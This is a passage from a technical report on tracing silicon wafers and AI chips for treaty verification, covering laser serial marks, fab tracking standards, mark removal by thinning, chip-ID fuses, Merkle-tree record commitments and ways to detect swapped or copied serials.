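Thickness is the easiest to measure, and reclaim firms already sort wafers by it, but it is hard to know how thick a particular wafer was originally. A wafer from the thick end of a 50-micrometre tolerance could lose 58 micrometres and still measure 767. Jensch and Thomson add that customers usually specify the starting thickness, so a buyer who planned ahead could order thicker wafers. The supplier could reduce both problems by measuring every wafer before shipping and giving inspectors the figure along with the serial. Inspectors could then detect a loss of 58 micrometres whatever the tolerance.

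Remains of the old mark are a second possible sign. If the forger stops grinding before reaching the bottom of the dots, shallow pits will remain, and a microscope may show them even if a wafer reader does not. Even if the forger grinds exactly to the bottom, X-ray images might show a pattern of strain where the dots used to be, because an infrared laser can leave strained silicon more than 12.5 micrometres beyond the hole. To be sure of removing the strained silicon too, the forger might have to take off up to 50 micrometres more. If the mark was 58 micrometres deep, this would leave the wafer about 667 micrometres thick. The X-ray check would fail if the supplier had used SUMCO's ultraviolet method, because there would be no strain to find.

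A laser can remove some marks without thinning the wafer. Iwase and Nadahara's patent covers melting a wrong mark flat with a laser and burning a correct one. But their dots are bumps only about half a micrometre high, and flattening a bump is very different from filling a hole 58 micrometres deep.

The new mark could also be detectable if the forger burned it into a finished wafer and did nothing more. Its walls would lack the facets that alkaline etching produces. Its rim might be several hundred nanometres high, as in Zhang and colleagues' dots, compared with a few tens of nanometres on a mark that the maker polished afterwards. If Christ and Maurantonio's result holds for modern lasers, the first hot furnace step would then produce dislocations and slip around the dots, making the damage easier to find as the wafer moved through the fab.

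A careful forger could avoid most of this by following the wafer maker's sequence of marking, etching and polishing. The steps are in public patents, and reclaim firms have the equipment. Pure Wafer lists laser marking before polishing, so a mark made in that order would get a polished rim, but it wouldn't be etched unless the firm added that step. Inspectors would also need to know what each supplier's genuine marks looked like when the wafer was made. SUMCO's patents alone cover marks with and without a rim, so an inspector without reference wafers could mistake a change in the supplier's method for a forgery.

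All the checks for a removed mark work only if the wafer once had one. If the substitute wafers came from a plant that never marked them, they would have their full thickness and no old dots, and the new mark would be the only physical evidence. A wafer maker cooperating in the evasion could also mark extra wafers on its normal production line, with serials that it kept out of its records or had already used on other wafers. Nobody could detect this by examining the wafers, because the marks would be physically genuine.

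## How a fab tracks each wafer

A wafer can have a genuine mark and still be missing from the supplier's accounts, so inspectors would need to check records as well as examine marks under a microscope. Fabs already keep detailed records of every wafer. The value of these records to a treaty depends partly on how often a camera reads the mark, rather than the fab assuming that the right wafer is in the right slot.

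### From shipping box to lot number

The first record is the label on the shipping box. For 300 mm wafers, SEMI's T3 standard requires two identical machine-readable labels, one on the box and one on the bag around it. They give less detail about the wafers' properties than ordinary commercial labels, because traceability systems now store that information. The supplier presumably sends those details in a data file that the fab looks up by scanning the label, but SEMI's public summary does not describe such a file.

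The fab then moves the wafers into a FOUP. A machine called a sorter can do this, reading each mark as it goes. Suppose it reads K7300422QQB7, the invented serial from the earlier example, and puts that wafer in slot 12. The MES, the fab's central software, assigns the wafers in the FOUP to lot 500, and its database could then hold this entry:

| Supplier serial | Fab number | Carrier | Slot |
|---|---|---|---|
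| K7300422QQB7 | Lot 500, wafer 12 | FOUP 0417 | 12 |

The carrier and slot change as the wafer moves through the fab. The first column, the link to the supplier, is optional.

Some fabs have burned a second number into the wafer. Bailey and Clark (1999), who worked for a company that sold wafer-tracking software, reported that many did this because operators could not reliably use the suppliers' long serials. The second mark took up space that could have held up to 1.5 percent more chips, and it added a laser step and a wash. Bailey and Clark argued that cameras and software made the second mark unnecessary.

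### Checking the carrier

When the FOUP arrives at a processing machine, called a tool, the tool exchanges messages with the host, the fab's control software. SEMI's E87 standard covers messages about the FOUP, and E90 covers messages about the wafers inside it. All 300 mm fabs require E87, according to *Introduction to the SEMI E87 Standard* by PDF Solutions, which sells fab software.

Critical Manufacturing's *Naming and Report Conventions*, a guide for users of the company's MES, lists the steps a tool follows. The tool first reads the identifier on the FOUP. If it cannot read or verify the identifier, it waits for the host to tell it to proceed or cancel. It then scans the slots to make a slot map, which shows which ones hold wafers. It also waits if a wafer is in an abnormal position or the map differs from the expected one. According to another of the company's guides, *Runtime Behavior*,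 an error at either step puts the carrier on hold.

The slot map shows that slot 12 holds a wafer but not which wafer it is. If somebody replaced wafer 12 with another disc, the map would stay the same.

A fab can also switch off some of these checks. One E87 setting makes a tool accept a carrier without reading its identifier if the reader is missing or out of service. A 2023 SEMI ballot included a change that would let a carrier pass the slot-map check without a scan.

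### Checking the wafer

SEMI first published E90 in 1999 and most recently revised it in November 2025. Under the standard, the factory system is responsible for managing information about wafers, and the tool provides the services the system needs to do so. The tool reports when it picks up a wafer, moves it, starts and finishes processing it, and returns it to a carrier. In Critical Manufacturing's template, each report includes the wafer's identifier, lot, location, source, destination and processing state.

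E90 also covers checking the serial. The host gives the tool a list of the serials it should find in each slot, and every wafer starts as "not confirmed". The tool's reader then tries to read the mark, with three possible results:

- The serial matches the list, and the tool marks the wafer as confirmed.
- The reader fails after several attempts, and the tool waits for the host.
- The reader finds a different serial, and the tool waits for the host.

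While the tool is waiting, the host can send one of two commands. "CancelSubstrate" puts the wafer in a failed state. "ProceedWithSubstrate" changes its state to confirmed, the same state it would have reached if the serial had matched.

An inspector who saw only a list of confirmed wafers could not tell which ones the host had accepted despite a wrong serial. The event log would show this, because E90 has a separate event for each way a wafer can be confirmed. But Critical Manufacturing's standard wafer report covers only movement and processing events, not the six identity events. Inspectors would also need those six events and the serial that the camera read.

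### How often a camera reads the mark

A tool can check a serial only if it has a reader, as PDF Solutions' *GEM and GEM300 Adoption* points out, and not every tool does. *Vision system tracks wafer processes* (Curran, 2003) describes a reader that the equipment maker Axcelis sold as an option on its ion implanters, machines that fire atoms into the silicon to change its electrical behaviour. Most of the implanters Axcelis was then installing in 300 mm fabs had the reader, which could read both T7 symbols and M12 strings. An Axcelis manager explained that if the identifier is "lot 500 and wafer 12", the tool uses the recipe for that lot. A supplier serial contains no fab lot number, so the fab must either have looked up the serial in its database or burned its own number into the wafer.

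Where a tool has no mark reader, the fab identifies each wafer by its slot in the carrier. When the host computer orders a job, it can list the wafers by their identifiers or give only the carrier and slot numbers. If it gives only the carrier and slot numbers, a whole lot can go through a tool without a camera reading any of the marks.

Wafers sometimes end up in the wrong slot or carrier. Bailey and Clark describe furnaces that process 200 wafers at once and may return some to the wrong carriers. Some tools return wafers in reverse order, so the wafer from slot 1 ends up in slot 25. Others close gaps between wafers. A printing tool may fail to align the last wafer of a lot, and an operator may later put that wafer in another lot's carrier.

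The most detailed public account of how a fab tracks each wafer is *OCR strategy for successful 100% single-wafer tracking* (Semiconductor Digest, 2003), by an engineer at Fab 30, AMD's former 200 mm processor plant in Dresden. The plant had more than 50 sorters, which read the mark on every wafer in a lot each time they handled it. They also shuffled the wafers into random order, which helps engineers tell whether a defect depends on a wafer's position in a tool. The database had to record a new slot position more than 60 times for each wafer, and any mismatch put the whole lot on hold.

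AMD found that many of the holds occurred because only one wafer in a lot was unreadable. It therefore let the host accept one such wafer per lot based on its slot, provided the sorter had read all the others correctly and the slot map matched the database. The rule cut read failures and calls to technicians by more than half. It was sensible for a fab trying to avoid mistakes, but it would let through one substitute wafer with a spoiled mark in every lot, or 4 percent of the wafers in lots of 25.

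Current fabs have published much less. Nikon, which sells equipment for inspecting marks, says that fabs need to read them at hundreds of steps. Vision Systems Design's *OCR System Reads Codes on Semiconductor Wafers* (2022) reports that a leading Taiwanese chipmaker was considering new readers for "strategic locations" in its factory, which suggests it did not plan one for every tool. Neither source gives the share of steps at which a fab relies on the slot alone. That share probably varies widely, and inspectors would have to ask each fab for it.

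### How well the readers work

Bailey and Clark put the time to read a full carrier of 25 wafers at less than 90 seconds, including aligning the wafers and checking the results. A current 200 mm machine takes less than a minute, according to HTT's *New WaferReaderDivision Brochure is out!* In the earlier swap example, the fab held 600 wafers in stock, or 24 full carriers. At 90 seconds per carrier, inspectors could read them all in 36 minutes, not counting the time to fetch them.

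Accuracy is harder to judge, because published tests rarely resemble production. *Laser marking micro ID for wafer identification* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) tested small codes on polished wafers with a commercial Cognex reader. The reader decoded every Data Matrix code measuring 3.88 by 0.65 mm, and the smallest code it could read at all was 2.33 by 0.53 mm. The standard T7 symbol is about 4 by 1 mm, so a fab could probably use a smaller mark on a clean wafer. All the dots were less than 4 micrometres deep, and the test does not show how well the codes would survive processing.

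Letters and digits are harder to read than dot codes because they have no error correction. Zhao, Xie and He (2023), in *Deep Learning Neural Network-Based Detection of Wafer Marking Character Recognition*, trained a neural network to read wafer characters against complex backgrounds. It found 99.1 percent of the characters, and 95.5 percent of its detections were correct. If it misses characters independently, about one 12-character string in ten would have at least one missing. Cognex's software therefore tries the T7 dot code first and reads the characters if processing has damaged the code, according to Vision Systems Design's *Cognex wafer reader has double the processing power*.

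In production, the main problem at AMD was that layers built up during processing covered the marks. The extent of the covering changed with each new product or process adjustment, and production staff resisted changing a process that worked well just to keep a mark clear. The marks' locations also varied. On reclaimed test wafers, the old mark was crossed out and the new one was 22 degrees from the notch. AMD eventually stored each mark's location in its database so that the sorter would look there first. Crossing out the old mark would also help inspectors, because both serials stay on the wafer.

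Even a very good reader will often fail in a large fab. If a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month and reads each one 60 times, a success rate of 99.9 percent would still leave 600 failures out of 600,000 readings. Inspectors could not treat each failure as a sign of cheating, but they could require the fab to save an image whenever a reading fails and to read the wafer again on another machine. AMD's sorters already saved such images, which engineers could view from their desks.

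### Why a fab would keep the supplier serial

One reason to record which supplier serial became which fab number is to trace defects to an ingot or a supplier. *End-to-End Yield Management for Compound Semiconductors Manufacturing* (Zamek, Huntley and Holt, 2025) describes this kind of analysis for silicon carbide, a material used in power electronics. Engineers can group defects by wafer supplier and by machine to find problems that appear only when a particular supplier's wafers go through a particular machine.

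The link can also break easily in the silicon carbide industry. Grinding and polishing remove any early physical mark, so the first identifier usually exists only in software. Later, different plants may add marks to the front or back of the wafer. Zamek and colleagues call tracking these changes crucial for tracing a wafer to its crystal and report that many manufacturers struggle to do it. They work for PDF Solutions, which sells software for this purpose, but their account is consistent with how often the identifiers change.

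Safety and liability are another reason for traceability. *Identification and Traceability in the Electrical and Electronics Industry* (2009), a guideline from the German manufacturers' association ZVEI, explains that a company that can trace its parts can recall fewer products when something goes wrong. Panasonic bases its traceability requirements for automotive parts on the quality standard ISO 9001 and its car-industry supplement, IATF 16949. But the ISO 9001 rule that Panasonic quotes applies only "when traceability is a requirement" and does not mention wafer serials. A fab could plausibly meet a customer's needs by recording which supplier batch went into which production lot.

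There is little public evidence that leading-edge fabs keep a record linking each wafer's supplier serial to their own number for it. AMD's Fab 30 comes closest to a documented case, since it read individual marks throughout production and linked them to a database. The article doesn't say outright that the wafer suppliers made those marks, but they probably did, because it mentions a change to "new wafer material" with the mark in a different place. The Axcelis and Taiwanese examples show that fabs read marks, but not that they store supplier serials with their own numbers or keep them for years.

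Inspectors could test a fab's records without waiting for it to publish anything. They could pick a few finished wafers, ask for the supplier serials, and compare the answers with the suppliers' shipping lists. A fab that kept the link between each wafer and its serial should be able to answer from its database. If a fab didn't, a treaty would have to require it to record the serials at wafer start, which should take little extra work where a sorter already reads the marks.

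### How far inspectors could trust the records

The strength of these records is their detail. In Critical Manufacturing's list, a normal visit to a tool produces at least seven movement and processing events for each wafer. A wafer that made 500 visits would generate at least 3,500 events, and E90 includes a timestamp for each change of location. To invent a history for a wafer it never processed, a fab would have to find free time on hundreds of tools and fit the false entries around the real ones. Hiding a wafer it did process would mean deleting entries from all those tools and explaining why they appeared to be idle. Either would be difficult to do consistently for thousands of wafers.

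The same records are much weaker evidence of which physical wafer the fab processed. If the fab in the swap example started its 200 substitutes under the missing serials, and every later job identified wafers by slot, hundreds of tools would record the false serials consistently. The fab wouldn't need to burn copied marks into the substitutes unless inspectors would read them. An inspector's reading of a few marks could therefore be better evidence of identity than thousands of entries in the MES.

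Wafers that leave production early are another weak point. A blank wafer that never reaches a tool has no processing history to check. If a wafer disappears later, its E90 status may be "lost", which covers both wafers that broke and wafers that somebody removed from the tool. Inspectors would need to see the pieces to check that a lost wafer had broken. A June 2026 proposal to revise E90, SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)*, leaves that definition unchanged but adds a status for wafers that engineers have reprocessed by hand after a fault.

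The inspected party also runs the software. It writes the rules for accepting an unreadable wafer, sends the command to proceed after a mismatch, and controls the database that stores the result. Inspectors would do better to copy the messages as they leave the tools, before the fab's software processes them. E87 and E90 standardise those messages, so the same logging program could work with equipment from many makers. The wafer readers might need separate arrangements, because SEMI now lists E118, the standard it approved in 2002 for connecting them to other equipment, as inactive. A fab could still tamper with a tool's software, so inspectors would need to check that too.

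Fabs would resist handing over this much data because full records could reveal the order of the process steps, the number of tools and the wafer failure rate. ZVEI's guideline separates data that companies exchange from data that they prefer to keep in-house to protect their know-how, and most of the data in an MES would fall into the second group. Inspectors might ask only for each wafer's serial, fab number, location and times, but they would then lose much of the detail that makes a false history hard to invent.

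To get around this, the fab could keep the full records and give inspectors a hash of them each day. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Inspectors could later choose a few wafers, examine their complete histories at the fab and check that the files still matched the hashes. This would stop the fab from rewriting old records after learning which wafers the inspectors had chosen, but not from entering a false serial in the first place.

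## When the mark disappears and the chip gets its own number

Inspectors can compare a fab's records with a wafer only while the wafer still has its mark. A cheat could grind the mark off, but ordinary production also removes it from many wafers. Finished chips are often much thinner than the wafers they start on because manufacturers remove silicon from the back, where the mark is.

### Grinding and sawing

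*Methods for selectively forming identification mark on semiconductor wafer*, a TSMC patent (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2021), describes how a new mark replaces the supplier's marks on a wafer. A 300 mm wafer arrives with two supplier marks on its back, the dot code and the line of 12 characters. The fab's tools read the characters from the back as they add each layer to the front. When the circuits are complete, the fab seals them under a protective layer and burns a new mark into that layer, for example six characters, a dash and four more. The wafer then goes to an outside packaging and testing firm, which grinds the back and removes both supplier marks. From then on, the firm tracks the wafer by the new mark on the front.

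The new number usually differs from the supplier's. Peng and colleagues write in their patent that the two are typically linked "in a computer database retained by the manufacturer". This adds to the limited public evidence that leading fabs keep such a link, but a patent describes what a company might do, so TSMC's plants may work differently.

Packaging firms grind off far more silicon than the depth of any known mark. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Thin Wafer Processing* says silicon interposers, the wiring layers that connect an AI processor to its memory, are about 100 micrometres thick. According to TrendForce, each die in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, is typically 30 to 50 micrometres thick. A module of 12 such dies and a base chip is thinner than one blank wafer.

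| Product | Silicon left (micrometres) | Silicon removed from a 775-micrometre wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer | About 100 | About 675 |
| HBM memory die | 30 to 50 | 725 to 745 |
| Chip with power wiring on its back | Less than 0.1 | Almost all |

The deepest marks described earlier go down 110 micrometres, and thinning removes about six times that depth even from an interposer wafer. Deeper marks wouldn't solve the problem, because a mark would have to go through 725 micrometres of silicon to show on the back of a 50-micrometre die.

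If nobody grinds the back, the mark lasts until the saw cuts the wafer into dies. The T7 symbol sits close to the wafer's edge, so most marks probably end up on scrap. A fab could keep those pieces as evidence that it had cut a particular wafer, but they would not identify the chips that came from it.

Some dies get a visible mark of their own. Laser Focus World's *Advanced wafer marking* describes how, before sawing the wafer, manufacturers burn the chip type and lot number into the backs of flip chips, which have no full plastic casing to print on. An inspector could use the lot number to narrow a chip's origin to about 25 wafers, but not to one.

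### When the fab grinds away the back itself

A newer way of building chips removes the supplier mark before the wafer leaves the fab. In a conventional chip, all the wiring is on the front. Power has to pass through a stack of about 15 wiring layers to reach the transistors, which wastes energy and takes up space that signal wires could use. Backside power delivery moves the power wiring to the other side of the transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Nears Production* describes the main steps:

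1. The fab builds the transistors and the signal wiring on the front of the wafer.
2. It bonds that side to a second wafer, the carrier.
3. It grinds and polishes the first wafer from the back until less than 100 nanometres of silicon is left.
4. It builds the power wiring on the newly exposed surface.

The first wafer needs the carrier because it is no longer stiff enough to support itself, as 3DTested's *Intel Details PowerVia Backside Power Delivery Technology* explains. AnandTech's *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech* describes Intel polishing the wafer down to the bottom of the transistor layer. SUMCO's mark is 58 micrometres deep, at least 580 times the thickness of the silicon that remains.

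Intel (2026) says its 18A process, which includes backside power, is already in high-volume manufacturing. Two variants, 18A-P and 18A-PT, use the same method. TSMC's first process of this kind is A16. *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026), a Korean news report from August, said that TSMC had finished developing and testing A16 and would start volume production in the fourth quarter. On 11 November, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still described A16 as a target for 2026 that had yet to bring in revenue. *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm* (Fan, 2026) describes Samsung as heavily committed to the technology too, but Samsung had not announced a production date when Semiconductor Engineering reviewed the three companies' plans.

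A16 matters most for a treaty because TSMC designed it for AI and other high-performance chips, as 李 reports in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*. Its power contacts connect directly to each transistor, and designs of this type leave only about 10 nanometres of the original silicon, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The 3 and 5 nanometre wafers used for today's leading accelerators keep their original backs until after they leave the fab. As accelerators move to A16 and its successors, inspectors will be able to read the supplier mark only before the fab grinds it away.

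### Two wafers, one set of chips

Published accounts of these processes explain the bonding but not how the fab identifies the bonded pair. Each pair can start with two supplier serials. Grinding destroys the serial on the circuit wafer, and bonding covers any mark on that wafer's front. If the carrier came with a standard mark on its back, that mark is now on the outside of the pair, and an inspector could read a genuine serial from a wafer with no circuits on it. If the fab later thinned the carrier, that serial would disappear too.

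The fab presumably tracks the pair in its MES. Suppose it bonds wafer 12 of lot 500, with the invented serial K7300422QQB7, to a carrier with the serial K7309160QQG6. The MES would need an entry that lists both wafers and identifies which one holds the circuits. Without that entry, nobody could tell from the bonded pair alone where the circuit wafer came from.

Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMI 3D-IC Standard Approved For TSVs* (2012) reported that SEMI was drafting a specification for identifying and marking bonded wafer stacks, though it is unclear whether SEMI ever adopted it. SEMI's guide to 300 mm wafer stacks (2014, reapproved in October 2025) lists T7 among its references. In a more recent proposal, SEMI notes that a bonding machine can have one reader for the target and others for the materials it attaches. The proposal probably concerns machines that place individual dies, but a wafer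 bonder with two readers could record both serials as it joined the wafers.

Bonding also changes the wafer balance. A fab that makes 5,000 wafers of chips with backside power uses 10,000 wafers, half of them as carriers. If reclaimed wafers were flat enough to serve as carriers, a fab could buy 10,000 new wafers, declare 5,000 of them as carriers, and secretly make more chips on those 5,000. To detect this, inspectors would have to count carriers separately and read their serials.

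Packaging firms use carriers too, but only temporarily, to support a wafer while they thin it. The carriers can be silicon or glass, and a firm can reuse one up to ten times, according to Semiconductor Engineering. A silicon carrier could therefore stay in stock for a long time without being started or scrapped, so it would need its own line in the account.

### A number stored in the chip

While the wafer is still whole, each die can get its own permanent number, the electronic chip ID (ECID). It typically encodes the fab's lot number, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer, as Naci Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. For example, the ID 500-12-04-07 could mean lot 500, wafer 12, column 4, row 7. The ECID does not normally include the supplier's serial.

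The fab writes the ID during wafer test, when a machine touches probes to each die to check whether it works. The die contains a row of tiny fuses, and the machine blows some of them by sending a current that breaks their metal link. An intact fuse can stand for 0 and a blown one for 1. Nobody can restore a blown fuse electrically.

This makes the number hard to change. In binary, 12 is 01100. By blowing more fuses, a forger could turn it into 01101, 01110 or 01111, which are 13, 14 and 15. Any other wafer number in a lot of 25 would require turning a 1 back into a 0, which is impossible. A chip designer could make even those three changes detectable by storing each digit alongside its opposite. Blowing another fuse would then leave a pair with two 1s, which is invalid.

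To write an arbitrary number, a forger would have to open the package, expose the silicon and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale. The forger would then have to reseal the package. Laboratories can look for damaged surfaces and mismatched materials. Cankaya suggests that they could also detect traces of the acid used to open the package, but found no published test of this. Altering thousands of chips this way would be much harder than re-marking thousands of wafers.

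Reading the ID is easier because an inspector can connect an adapter to the chip's test port, a standard interface with four or five pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. A treaty would have to require chip designers to leave the ID readable through that port and to tell inspectors how to decode it.

A conventional wafer normally still has its supplier mark during wafer test, so an inspector could watch a camera read the supplier serial just before the machine wrote the chip IDs. On a wafer with backside power, the mark is gone before the chips are complete enough to test, so the machine has to get the wafer's identity from the fab's records or from a newer mark.

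### The link that exists only in a database

To trace a finished chip to the plant that grew its silicon, an inspector would need three pieces of information:

1. The chip ID gives lot 500, wafer 12.
2. The fab's database shows that this wafer had the supplier serial K7300422QQB7.
3. The supplier's records show which ingot the wafer came from and where it was shipped.

The chip holds the first of these, and a company other than the fab holds the third. Once the mark is gone, the second exists only in the fab's own database. If the fab changed that entry to a different wafer, nothing on the chip would reveal the change.

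The fab could avoid that dependence by storing the supplier serial in the chip as well. The ten characters that identify the supplier and the wafer fit into 52 bits, so this would take 52 more fuses in the simplest design. The supplier serial would then stay with the chip permanently, but the fab would still decide what to write there and could record a false serial.

Industry interest in better records is growing. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarises a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of the chip company AMD, who argued for a continuous record from raw wafer to finished device, protected by cryptography and checked by outside auditors. In September 2025, SEMI (2025) published T26, a standard for tracing electronics through a ledger shared by companies across the supply chain. Neither the proposed record nor the standard would by itself stop a fab from entering a false serial.

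### Making later changes visible

Cankaya proposes a simpler step that TSMC could take alone, which is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip records. One reason is that an insider helping smugglers could alter those records to hide which chips had gone missing. In December 2025, US authorities shut down a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips to China. The fingerprint is also meant to help give a future treaty a trustworthy list of the chips that exist. Cankaya infers that TSMC has the records because chip IDs are common, but cites no TSMC document that confirms it.

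The fingerprint would come from a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many entries into a single hash. Cankaya's version covers chip IDs. The example below adds supplier serials and uses one chip from each of four wafers. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Supplier serial | Chip ID | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K7300422QQB7 | 500-12-04-07 | 9C41 |
| 2 | K7300423QQC7 | 500-13-04-07 | 27B0 |
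| 3 | K7300424QQD7 | 500-14-04-07 | E5D8 |
| 4 | K7300425QQE7 | 500-15-04-07 | 0A6F |

TSMC would join the first two hashes and calculate a new hash from them, say 71E3. It would do the same with the last two and get C894. It would then join 71E3 and C894 and calculate the root, 4B2D. It would publish only the root and keep the entries private.

Suppose an inspector later finds the chip listed in entry 3. TSMC shows the inspector that entry and two other hashes, 0A6F and 71E3. The inspector calculates E5D8 from the entry, combines it with 0A6F to get C894, and then combines 71E3 with C894 to get 4B2D. This matches the published root, so the entry was in the records when TSMC published the root. Even with a million entries, the inspector would need only about 20 extra hashes.

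If somebody had since changed the supplier serial in entry 3, its hash would change, and so would every hash calculated from it. With a real hash function, finding a false entry that still led to 4B2D would be practically impossible. TSMC would publish a new root with each batch, so an insider could not secretly add a missing chip to an old batch either.

Cankaya says that the commitment would reveal no sensitive information, but that depends on how the entries are hashed. Serials and chip IDs often follow a pattern, so an inspector who received the hash 0A6F could guess possible contents for entry 4 and hash each guess until one matched. TSMC could prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and revealing that number only when it disclosed the entry.

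A Merkle root cannot show that an entry was true when TSMC made it. In the earlier swap example, a fab replaced 200 wafers and recorded the substitutes under the missing wafers' serials. A Merkle tree would preserve those false entries. The entries could still help inspectors later. If one of the missing wafers turned up at a secret site, the fab could not change its record that the wafer had already become chips.

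A root cannot show that the list is complete either. If the fab made chips from a fifth wafer and left them off the list, the four entries would still produce a valid root. Inspectors who found one of those chips could ask TSMC to prove that its ID was in the tree, and TSMC could not. Until they found one, they would have no reason to suspect the chips existed.

Cankaya calls this risk somewhat contrived, because TSMC would have had to make secret chips without anyone noticing, before governments had much reason to want them. That argument is fair for chips made before a treaty was in prospect, but weaker for chips made afterwards, and weaker still if the fab belongs to a state that wants to cheat.

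Only the fab assigns chip IDs, so no other company has a list to compare with the fab's. Supplier serials would help because the supplier knows which wafers it shipped. If it delivered five wafers and the fab's tree accounted for four, inspectors could ask what had happened to the fifth. They would need to see all the serials in the tree, and the check would fail if the supplier had left the fifth wafer out of its own records.

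### What a finished chip can tell an inspector

An inspector holding an AI chip can learn from its chip ID but not from the supplier serial, which is no longer there.

| Question | Chip ID | Supplier serial |
|---|---|---|
| Can the inspector read it from the chip? | Yes, through the test port | No, unless the fab stored it in the fuses |
| Which fab wafer did the chip come from? | Usually gives the lot and wafer number | Only with the fab's database |
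| Who made the silicon? | Only with the fab's database | The supplier code gives the answer |
| Is the chip on the declared list? | Yes or no, if the fab provides the list | Can show only whether the wafer was declared |
| Are any blank wafers missing? | Cannot show this | Can show this if supplier and fab records are complete |

A chip ID is therefore better for investigating a chip found somewhere it shouldn't be. A supplier serial is more useful earlier, when inspectors are checking whether all the blank wafers that reached a fab went into declared production.

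The table describes a single die, but an AI accelerator contains many. One with eight stacks of 12 memory dies would have 96 memory dies, eight base dies and the processor, and each die could come from a different wafer. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* describes software that traces every memory die in a stack back to its wafer lot. For chips in general, PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142* explains that SEMI's E142 standard defines a map that can store an ID and other data for each position on a wafer. Sun's *Standard for Substrate Mapping Recently Updated* reports that a revision added traceability features and extended the maps to circuit boards.

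Even with complete maps, tracing a whole accelerator back to its blank wafers would require records from the processor's fab, the memory maker and the packaging firm. The interposer could be the hardest part to trace. If it contains only wiring, it has no circuit to report an ID, and the packaging firm has ground away the back of the wafer it came from.

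## Copied serials and recognising a wafer by its own features

A complete set of records can still describe the wrong wafer, most simply if someone copies a serial onto a second wafer. The copied serial has the right format, passes its check and appears on the supplier's list, so neither wafer looks suspicious by itself. To catch the copy, inspectors would have to see both wafers, compare their records, or find a physical difference between the copy and the wafer the supplier shipped under that serial.

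### One serial at two sites

Suppose a supplier ships the wafer with the invented serial K7300422QQB7 to Fab A. Someone burns the same serial onto another blank wafer. Fabs A and B are both supposed to report every serial to a shared database at wafer start.

| What happens | What the database shows |
|---|---|
| The copy goes to Fab B, and both fabs report | Two wafer starts under one serial |
| Fab B reports first, and the database has no shipping data | Nothing wrong until Fab A starts the genuine wafer, which then looks like the copy |
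| Fab B reports first, and the database lists destinations | A wafer shipped to Fab A has turned up at Fab B |
| The copy goes to Fab B, which does not report it | One normal wafer start at Fab A |
| The copy goes to Fab A, and the genuine wafer goes to a secret site | One normal wafer start at Fab A |

The last row is the earlier swap example, and it matters most for a treaty. Checking for duplicate serials is effective against counterfeiters because they have to sell copies where people scan them. In a diversion, the copy replaces the genuine wafer, which disappears, so the database receives only one report of that serial.

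The medicine trade shows that a database can catch copied serials. The European Medicines Agency's *EMA alerts EU patients and healthcare professionals to reports of falsified Ozempic* describes a 2023 case in which fake pens of the diabetes drug carried serials from genuine packs. When wholesalers scanned the fake packs, an EU-wide system showed the serials as inactive, presumably because pharmacies had already dispensed the genuine ones. A wafer database could mark each serial inactive once a fab began processing the wafer.

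Even then, a copy may pass if someone scans it before the original, as Pharmaceutical Commerce's *The Dark Side* (2026) warns. The article adds that some systems allow repeated scans to avoid delaying normal business. Fabs face the same temptation, and AMD made a similar compromise with its rule of accepting one unreadable wafer per lot.

Spot checks are a poor way to find duplicates because inspectors have to see both wafers of a pair. If they read a random 10 percent of the wafers at each of two fabs, they would have a 1 percent chance of seeing both copies of a given duplicated serial. With 200 duplicated serials, they would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one pair. With 20, the chance would be about 18 percent. Comparing the two fabs' complete lists would find every pair if both fabs reported honestly.

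Zanetti, Capkun and Juels studied the same problem with radio tags on goods in *Tailing RFID Tags for Clone Detection*. They describe supply chains with "blind zones", where nobody reads the tags or reports the readings. Their model also lets an adversary control some readers, making them ignore a real tag or report one that isn't there. An inspected fab would have the same power over its own wafer readers.

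Their defence is to store a short random string on each tag and have every reader replace one symbol, in a fixed order. A genuine tag might go from AXC to AXY and then to WXY. If the database receives AXY followed by AML, two symbols have changed at once, so a second tag must be in circulation. Lehtonen and Ostojic (2009) also write a new random number at each scan, which exposes a copy as soon as someone has scanned both tags. But a laser can't rewrite a mark in silicon, and neither method would detect a genuine item that left the system for good.

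Pooling records can also expose commercial information. In *Privacy-preserving Clone Detection for RFID-enabled Supply Chains*, Zanetti, Fellmann and Čapkun note that detecting clones usually requires companies to share private information, and they propose a method that protects it. For wafers, each fab could send its serials only to the inspectors, keeping them from its competitors.

### When the supplier takes part

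A supplier that wanted to help someone cheat could mark two wafers with the same serial, then send one to a declared fab and the other to a secret site. The supplier would list one wafer as shipped, and the fab would list one as received. The fab might know nothing about the second wafer and would pass every inspection.

The supplier could also give the extra wafer a new serial and leave it out of the records. An honest fab that received the wafer would expose the supplier by reporting a serial that isn't on the supplier's list, but a fab that was part of the scheme would leave the wafer out of its records too.

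Comparing the two sets of records is therefore useful only if the supplier and the fab are unlikely to cooperate. The comparison provides stronger evidence when they are in countries with opposing interests than when one government has authority over both, as in Taiwan, which has leading fabs and its own wafer plants.

To catch a dishonest supplier, inspectors would have to check how many wafers it made, for example by measuring its ingots. If each wafer uses 1 mm of ingot, including the silicon lost in slicing and polishing, a 1.5-metre ingot should yield 1,500 wafers. If the supplier reports 1,440 wafers and 60 breakages, inspectors can ask for the pieces. A standard 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 60 broken ones should weigh at least 7.6 kg. The supplier could make up the weight with other scrap, so inspectors would need to collect the pieces soon after each breakage.

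A camera at each marking laser could also record every serial as the laser burned it, which would reveal duplicates immediately. The camera would not catch a wafer that left the line unmarked, but the ingot measurements might show that one was missing.

### Signed and unpredictable codes

A digital signature would stop forgers from inventing new serials. It would not stop them from copying a genuine serial and its signature together.

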